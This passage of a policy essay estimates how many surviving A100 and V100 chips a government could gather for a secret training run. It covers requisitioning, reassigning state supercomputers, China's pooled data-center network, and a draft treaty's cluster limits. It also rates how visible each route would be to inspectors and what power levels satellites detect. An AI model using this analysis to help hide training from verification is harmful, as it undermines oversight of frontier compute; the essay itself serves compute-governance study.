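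The opposing case rests mostly on foreign ownership. Outside the United States and China, American and Chinese companies run most of the large cloud regions. If the South Korean government seized Amazon's A100s in Seoul, it would hold the racks, but Amazon controls its servers with its own cards and software and could lock them remotely. Technicians might have to move the A100 boards into compatible servers to use them. Amazon could also bring a claim under an investment treaty, and the US government could retaliate by withholding newer chips, which would deprive South Korea of far more computing power than it had gained.

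Publicity also helps small owners evade a decree. If they have a week to declare their A100s, they can use it to sell the cards abroad or hide them, which is especially easy with loose cards.

The first argument is stronger for the United States and China, where domestic companies own most of the large fleets, and the second is stronger almost everywhere else. In both cases, scattered ownership makes a secret requisition much harder than an open one, because each additional order could leak.

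### Machines the state already controls

A government with its own supercomputers can avoid most of these problems by changing who gets to use them. The US Department of Energy decides how researchers may use about 80% of the time on Perlmutter, its A100 machine in California. The director of the center that runs Perlmutter holds another 10% in reserve, which is equivalent to using all 7,168 of its A100s for 36 days a year.

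Laboratories have also moved entire machines out of public view. Scientists used Sierra, the V100 machine at Lawrence Livermore, for unclassified research when it was new. In 2019 the laboratory switched it to a classified network for nuclear weapons work, as planned. Sierra stayed in the public rankings, but outsiders could no longer see what it was computing. An inspector may know a machine's size, owner and address but nothing about its use.

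Reassigning hardware is easy to justify in an emergency. In March 2020, American laboratories, universities and companies formed a consortium that offered computing time for Covid-19 research. It started with 16 supercomputers containing about 34,000 GPUs, most of them V100s in the Summit supercomputer. Owners joined voluntarily and kept their machines, and a panel matched each research project to a suitable machine.

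The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025, is a more permanent effort. His order instructed the Department of Energy to build a shared platform for AI research on its laboratories' supercomputers, and gave it 90 days to identify the computing resources it could use, including those available through companies. The department therefore has a reason to compile the kind of inventory that outsiders lack.

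State-owned companies are a little harder to direct. The Saudi state owns more than 80% of Aramco, and the Russian and Brazilian states control Sber and Petrobras. All three companies have V100s on record, and Sber and Petrobras also have A100s. A government can appoint managers willing to lend out a cluster, but all three companies have private shareholders, who may object if the company gives away computing time it needs for its own business, such as finding oil. Brazilian law also requires state companies to disclose what their public-interest duties cost. An oil company's cluster is still convenient for a government that wants to avoid notice, because outsiders expect it to run at full power for weeks.

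### China's effort to connect its data centers

China has the most ambitious plan to pool computing power. Its "East Data, West Computing" program, started in 2022, encourages companies to build data centers in inland provinces, where land and power are cheap, to serve the coastal cities. Local governments and investors built too many. Reuters reported in July 2025 that the centers were using only an estimated 20 to 30% of their capacity, and that the industry ministry was working with China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom on a network for selling the unused capacity. The ministry aims to connect public computing centers nationwide under common standards by 2028.

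In such a network, each center installs software that reports which chips it has and how many are free. A customer submits a program, its data and its requirements, such as 64 A100s for two days. A scheduler picks a center with enough free chips, sends the job there and returns the results. The chips stay in their racks, and their owner still pays for the electricity.

The scheduler also needs a current list of chips at every center, which a government would want before requisitioning them. In a mobilization, the state might not need to requisition the chips, because the three companies building the network are state-owned telecom operators and could move military jobs to the front of every queue by changing a setting. Datenna lists telecommunications among the sectors that the revised law obliges to support national defense. The Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *Beijing is preparing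 a legal framework for mobilizing resources* lists information infrastructure among the resources the state can use during mobilization. There is no public evidence that China designed the network for this purpose, and a glut of unused data centers is sufficient reason to build it.

Chips pooled across several centers are less useful for training than the same number in one center. Suppose ten centers each have 1,000 A100s, 700 of them idle. The network has 7,000 free chips, but no center can offer more than 700 together. The network can handle 100 separate jobs that need 70 chips each, but it is poorly suited to one job that needs 7,000.

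The connections between centers are the reason. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on several machines means repeatedly exchanging about 140 gigabytes of updates, at 16 bits per parameter. Over a 100-gigabit line between cities, which carries 12.5 gigabytes a second, that takes

140 ÷ 12.5 ≈ 11 seconds.

The transfer takes about a quarter of a second at 600 gigabytes a second, the speed between A100 modules on one board. Newer training methods spend less time on transfers by exchanging updates only once every few hundred steps, but they are harder to run well, particularly if the centers have different chips. Many Chinese centers use Huawei's processors, which can't run programs written for Nvidia's chips unless the code is changed.

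Moving the chips into one building solves the network problem and creates others. The 10,000 A100s in 1,250 eight-chip servers weigh about 150 tons, which eight or so large trucks could carry. Finding somewhere to plug them in is harder, because each server can draw up to 6.5 kilowatts:

1,250 × 6.5 kW ≈ 8 megawatts.

Including cooling, the site would need around 10 megawatts, about the level at which satellite imagery reliably reveals data centers. It would also need racks, network switches and technicians to test every machine after the move, so the servers would probably be out of use for weeks or months. If the chips stayed where they are, a scheduler could start assigning jobs to them within hours, and satellites would have no new building to detect.

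## How much one government could gather

A government that wants to train a model on old accelerators can't use every chip inside its borders. Some have failed, and some belong to owners it can't find or persuade. Others are too scattered to work on the same job. A simple formula separates these losses:

gatherable chips = stock in the country × share still working × share obtainable × share usable in connected clusters.

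"Obtainable" chips are those the government could requisition, rent, buy or reassign from its own laboratories. Suppose a country has 100,000 A100s and 80% still work. If the government can obtain a quarter of the working chips, and half of those are in servers on fast shared networks, it has 10,000 chips for a large training run.

### From chips to a training run

Training never reaches a chip's peak rate, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. If an A100 averages 35% of its peak, which is a reasonable assumption for a well-connected cluster, 90 days of work comes to

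(3.12 × 10¹⁴) × 0.35 × (90 × 86,400) ≈ 8.5 × 10²⁰ operations.

A V100 would perform 3.4 × 10²⁰ operations. Output would be lower with slow links between sites, power shortages and the A100's lack of the 8-bit floating-point format that newer training methods use.

| Size of training run | A100s needed for 90 days | Who has that many |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 1,200 | Eleven owners in the public cluster records, some across several machines |
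| 10²⁵ | 11,800 | Meta and the owners of Leonardo, among those on record |
| 10²⁶ | 118,000 | The United States and China, counting all owners together |
| 10²⁷ | 1.2 million | Nobody, if A100s last five years on average |

### Why the obtainable share is the hardest to estimate

Nvidia's accounts allow an estimate of the stock to within about a factor of two, and between 55% and 100% of A100s probably still work. The share that is networked together is less certain, but a government can raise it by buying network equipment and moving servers.

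There is no comparable evidence for the share a government could obtain, because no country is known to have forced owners to hand over accelerators. The closest evidence is on how many chips can be found. Pilz and colleagues found only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, while Epoch names an owner for 78% of AI chips. Even when a government knows who the owner is, a bank may refuse to give up servers it uses every day, and a cloud company may offer only its idle ones.

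The cases below use a low value of 10% and a high value of 80% for China and the United States. That eightfold range is wider than the range from the other three factors combined. The Italian cases use 50% and 100% because they involve only one known machine. The connected shares are also judgments rather than measurements.

| Case | Stock | Working | Obtainable | Connected | Chips gathered | Operations in 90 days |
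|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy (Leonardo only), low | 13,824 | 90% | 50% | 90% | 5,600 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Italy (Leonardo only), high | 13,824 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 13,824 | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| China, low | 170,000 | 75% | 10% | 50% | 6,400 | 5.4 × 10²⁴ |
| China, high | 220,000 | 100% | 80% | 90% | 158,000 | 1.3 × 10²⁶ |
| United States, low | 500,000 | 55% | 10% | 50% | 13,800 | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| United States, high | 1 million | 100% | 80% | 90% | 720,000 | 6.1 × 10²⁶ |

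China has at least twelve times as many chips as Leonardo, but its low case is only slightly above Italy's. A state can get as much from one connected machine that it already helps to run as from a much larger number of chips in other people's buildings.

The table leaves out V100s because nobody has estimated how many each country has. If V100s last five years on average, 80,000 would remain worldwide, and together they could perform 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. An average life of nine years would leave 730,000, enough to perform 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations in the same period.

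### Italy

Running all of Leonardo's A100s for 90 days would produce

13,824 × (8.5 × 10²⁰) ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

The main doubt is political, because Italy shares Leonardo with the European Union. The low case therefore assumes that Italy controls only half of the machine. Italy also has A100s in commercial cloud regions and perhaps some working V100s at Eni, but it could gather more than twice Leonardo's total only if those fleets were much larger than the records suggest.

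### China

Chinese customers lawfully bought 240,000 to 360,000 A100s and A800s. About 70,000 to 140,000 of these were A100s bought before 2022, which are the most likely to have failed or been replaced. Excluding them leaves 170,000 to 220,000.

If 200,000 chips work and the state obtains every one, they could perform 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. A fifth of them could perform 3.4 × 10²⁵. Both figures assume that the chips run in clusters as efficient as Leonardo, which is optimistic for servers collected from many companies. Smuggled A100s might add a few tens of thousands of chips.

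These chips are no longer most of what China has. Epoch AI's median estimate is that Chinese customers have officially bought Nvidia chips equivalent to 400,000 H100s since 2022. The 200,000 A100s and A800s are equivalent to about 63,000 H100s, or a sixth of that total.

### The United States

The US stock takes more steps to derive because the data show who owns the chips, not where they are. The five American hyperscalers bought 680,000 to 850,000 A100s. In the 2023 census of cloud regions, between a third and a little over half of the A100 regions outside China were American, and the experts interviewed thought American regions had more of each chip than other regions. It seems reasonable to assume that half to three-quarters of these A100s are in the United States, which gives 340,000 to 640,000.

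Other buyers outside China bought 500,000 to 800,000 chips. If a third to a half of those are in the United States, they add 170,000 to 400,000, for a total of roughly half a million to a million. The total would be lower if Americans have since sold some of their chips abroad.

Most of this stock is therefore in hyperscalers' data centers, and the rest is spread among smaller clouds, businesses, universities and laboratories. Public records show only about 34,000 A100s in the country, which is 3 to 7% of the estimate. Nearly half of those 34,000 are Meta's.

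The government could run 8 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days on the Department of Energy's Perlmutter and Polaris, which have 9,400 A100s between them, without requisitioning any hardware. To reach 10²⁶, it would need between a fifth and two-thirds of the working A100s that the hyperscalers have in the country. It would have little reason to gather them if it could instead get 37,000 H100s, which would have the same peak arithmetic throughput.

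### Compared with a Claude model

Anthropic gave a direct point of comparison for these numbers in December 2026, when its chief science officer said that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) quotes the company as adding that many used "considerably less", and reports that an Anthropic co-founder confirmed that the figure includes training done after a model's initial run.

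The full 200,000 Chinese chips would exceed that ceiling by 70%. A fifth of those chips would reach a third of the ceiling, and Leonardo would reach an eighth. Anthropic gave only an upper limit, so nobody outside the company can tell which Claude models, if any, took as little as 1.2 × 10²⁵.

A government without Anthropic's methods and data would need more computing power than Anthropic did to reproduce the model. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, believes the company trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology news site.

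The statement also covers only "most" models, which may leave out the strongest. In a reply to backslashN, the commenter Vladimir Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5.0, one of Anthropic's most capable models, took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. That would require all the A100s in the Chinese case and about 150,000 more.

Anthropic had supported 10²⁶ operations as a starting point for regulation in California, but IT之家 reports that since June it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers because the higher threshold misses some capable models. The Leonardo supercomputer could reach 10²⁵ operations in 77 days.

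### The draft treaty's limits

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is much stricter. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a total Leonardo could reach in eight days, and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². It covers AI chips made with 28-nanometer or more advanced technology, including old ones such as the V100 and A100.

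It would also forbid anyone to keep a group of chips worth more than 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. In arithmetic, that is 15,824 trillion 16-bit operations a second:

15,824 ÷ 312 ≈ 50.7,

so 50 A100s would be allowed and 51 would not. But a group also crosses the line if its chips have more memory than 16 H100s, which is 1,280 gigabytes. Old chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so they reach the memory limit first.

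| Chip | Smallest number over the arithmetic limit | Smallest number over the memory limit | Full eight-chip servers allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100, 80 GB | 51 | 17 | 2 |
| A100, 40 GB | 51 | 33 | 4 |
| V100 module, 32 GB | 127 | 41 | 5 |
| V100 module, 16 GB | 127 | 81 | 10 |

Chips count together if they are in the same building, share a fast enough connection, or work on the same job. The draft sets the memory limit partly to prevent illicit training spread over many small sites.

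The aim is to make a forbidden training run impractically slow on unmonitored hardware. Fifty A100s at 35% utilization would take almost six years to reach 10²⁴ operations. Sixteen would take 18 years, but they could reach the 10²² monitoring threshold in just over two months.

### Who would fall below the threshold

Almost none of the A100 owners with a published cluster would escape the draft's coverage. The smallest entry in the State of AI Report's index is Gadi, in Australia, with 16 A100s, and the next smallest has 352. Even Gadi would probably be covered, because its A100s are part of a larger supercomputer and the draft gives "every supercomputer" as an example of a covered cluster.

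The owners below the line are mostly ones that public records miss:

- a research group with one or two servers of 80-gigabyte A100s;
- a small company with a few cards for running finished models;
- a hobbyist with a V100 module and an adapter;
- the Chinese telecommunications institute that bought four A100s, if it has no others.

A university department with ten eight-chip A100 servers in one room would be well above the threshold. A parts dealer with no chips running might be too, because the definition applies to "any set of AI chips", which on a plain reading includes 81 loose V100 modules on a shelf. At $100 each, those modules would cost about $8,100.

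That price weakens one of the reasons for setting the limit at 16 H100s. Scher and colleagues wanted a limit that ordinary people would not cross by accident, and they note that 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Equivalent old chips now cost much less second-hand, though a buyer would still need servers and electricity.

The threshold might not stay at 16 for long. The same paper cites research showing that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. Inspectors would have to shrink the permitted cluster at the same rate to keep the same control over what unmonitored chips can train. The arithmetic limit would fall from about 51 A100s to 17 after one year and six after two. This is one reason the draft also restricts research on more efficient training. According to the paper, even consumer computers could eventually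 become dangerous without that restriction.

### What a register would count

Scher and colleagues would back up compulsory declarations with intelligence work, inspections and tips from whistleblowers. They think voluntary registration would not be enough, because the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips.

Earlier proposals would record the chips themselves, as in the register of serial numbers modeled on arms control, or their movements, as in CNAS's rule for transfers of more than 100 chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes recording how chips are used. Each AI company would keep a database of all its computing jobs, listing the type of chip, the number of GPU-hours and the purpose of each job, and would publish totals. An A100 would appear only while an AI company was using it, so the databases would miss any A100s in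 an oil company's data center or a warehouse.

Dean and Larsen think that the basic version would be too easy to cheat, but that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6%. For a company using the equivalent of a million H100s, a 6% error would be 60,000 H100-equivalents, or 190,000 A100s. That is nearly as many as the 200,000 chips in the Chinese case, so finding every old A100 would add little assurance if the accounts for new chips were no more accurate than this.

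Published estimates of undeclared computing power also emphasize newer hardware. The closest available figure is Epoch AI's estimate of chips smuggled into China. Even its low end, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, is almost five times the computing power of the 200,000 A100s and A800s. No similar estimate exists for old chips that governments or companies have never declared.

### How visible each route would be

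An inspector's chance of noticing depends on how the government gets the chips as well as how many it gets.

| Route | People outside the program who would know | Evidence an inspector could request | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reassigning the state's own machines | Staff and researchers who lose their time on the machine | Job logs and allocation records | Low |
| Renting | The cloud company's staff | Contracts, bills and usage records | Low to medium |
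| Buying used chips | Dealers and customs officers | Invoices and serial numbers | Medium |
| Requisitioning | Owners, tenants and sometimes courts | Orders and compensation payments | Medium to high |
| Moving chips to a new site | Power companies, builders and local residents | Electricity records and satellite images | High for large sites |

These ratings are rough and assume the country has agreed to inspections. Reassignment rates low because a supercomputer uses about the same power whatever it computes, so an inspector needs access to its records.

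Larger pools are easier to detect. A single site with the 118,000 A100s needed for 10²⁶ operations in 90 days would draw about 96 megawatts before cooling, more than nine times the level at which satellites reliably find data centers. The 11,800 A100s needed for 10²⁵ operations would draw slightly less than 10 megawatts before cooling, close to that level. A site for 10²⁴ operations would be small enough that inspectors would depend on ownership records and people willing to talk.

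### Does the stock still matter?

One argument for ignoring these chips is that A100s and A800s make up at most about 1% of the world's AI computing power, and that share is falling. Josh You of Epoch AI reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. At Amazon's on-demand price, a run of 10²⁶ operations on A100s would cost about $700 million, or 7% of that quarter's spending.

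The comparison also shows that the final run is only a small part of a developer's work. Developers first use a great deal of computing power to find out which training methods work, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer. A government that gathered just enough A100s for one run would have none left for those experiments. It could copy published methods, but it would be taking a large risk by relying on getting the run right the first time.

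Scher and colleagues reply that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips. If 12,000 A100s are enough to train a dangerous model, it doesn't matter that the rest of the world has 50 million H100-equivalents. The number needed also keeps falling as training methods improve.

This worries people who want to slow AI development by monitoring hardware. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a scenario, Plan A, in which the world delays superintelligence until 2040 and makes all AI research public. The commenter backslashN argues that publishing research is safe only while every cluster big enough to exploit it is monitored, and that Anthropic's figures suggest unmonitored clusters may soon be big enough, or already are. Another commenter on the same page concludes that secret projects are easier than Plan A assumed, so the pause could not last as long.

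Old hardware may benefit less from new methods than this argument implies. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses experiments comparing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. Switching to the transformer was equivalent to having about six times as much computing power in runs of 10¹⁵ operations and 28 times as much in runs of 10¹⁷. If other improvements behave the same way, a method that greatly reduces the computing power Anthropic needs may help much less on a dozen A100s. The objection is weaker for a national pool, since a run of 10²⁵ operations is only ten times smaller than one of 10²⁶.

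The obtainable share determines how much a government can gather, but settling the dispute depends on how many operations a dangerous model needs. All the world's surviving A100s would probably be too few for 10²⁷ operations, while Italy has enough in one building for 10²⁵. Nesov makes the same point in reply to backslashN, and guesses that methods developed in 2026 could reproduce Fable 5.0 with about 10²⁶ operations.

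How fast that number falls matters just as much. If it falls threefold a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would be within Leonardo's reach in about two years. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* estimates much slower progress, with improvements to the core learning method since 2018, apart from the transformer, raising efficiency by only about 30% a year. At that rate, the model would be within reach in about eight years, by which time few of Leonardo's A100s may still work. The essay treats some other sources of progress separately, so 30% is best read as a low estimate.

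Chips are also failing over time, while training a given model takes fewer operations. The table shows how the largest model that A100s bought in mid-2022 could train would change between December 2026 and December 2028. Models are measured by the number of operations needed to train them today.

| Yearly gain in training efficiency | Chips last 5 years on average | Chips last 9 years on average |
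|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.3 times as large | 8.6 times as large |
| 1.3 times | 0.4 times as large | 1.6 times as large |

If progress is fast, the old stock becomes more important even if three-quarters of the chips working today fail. It becomes less important only if progress is slow and the chips also wear out early.

Some AI companies are discussing limits that don't count operations. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responds to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist that companies pause at agreed levels of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a newly trained model predicts text. Such limits could restrain developers who report their results, but they wouldn't help detect a government training a model on undeclared A100s. To detect that, an inspector needs to know how much hardware the training would take, and AI companies have the best evidence.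 Most of them keep their training figures secret for competitive reasons, as Anthropic did until December.
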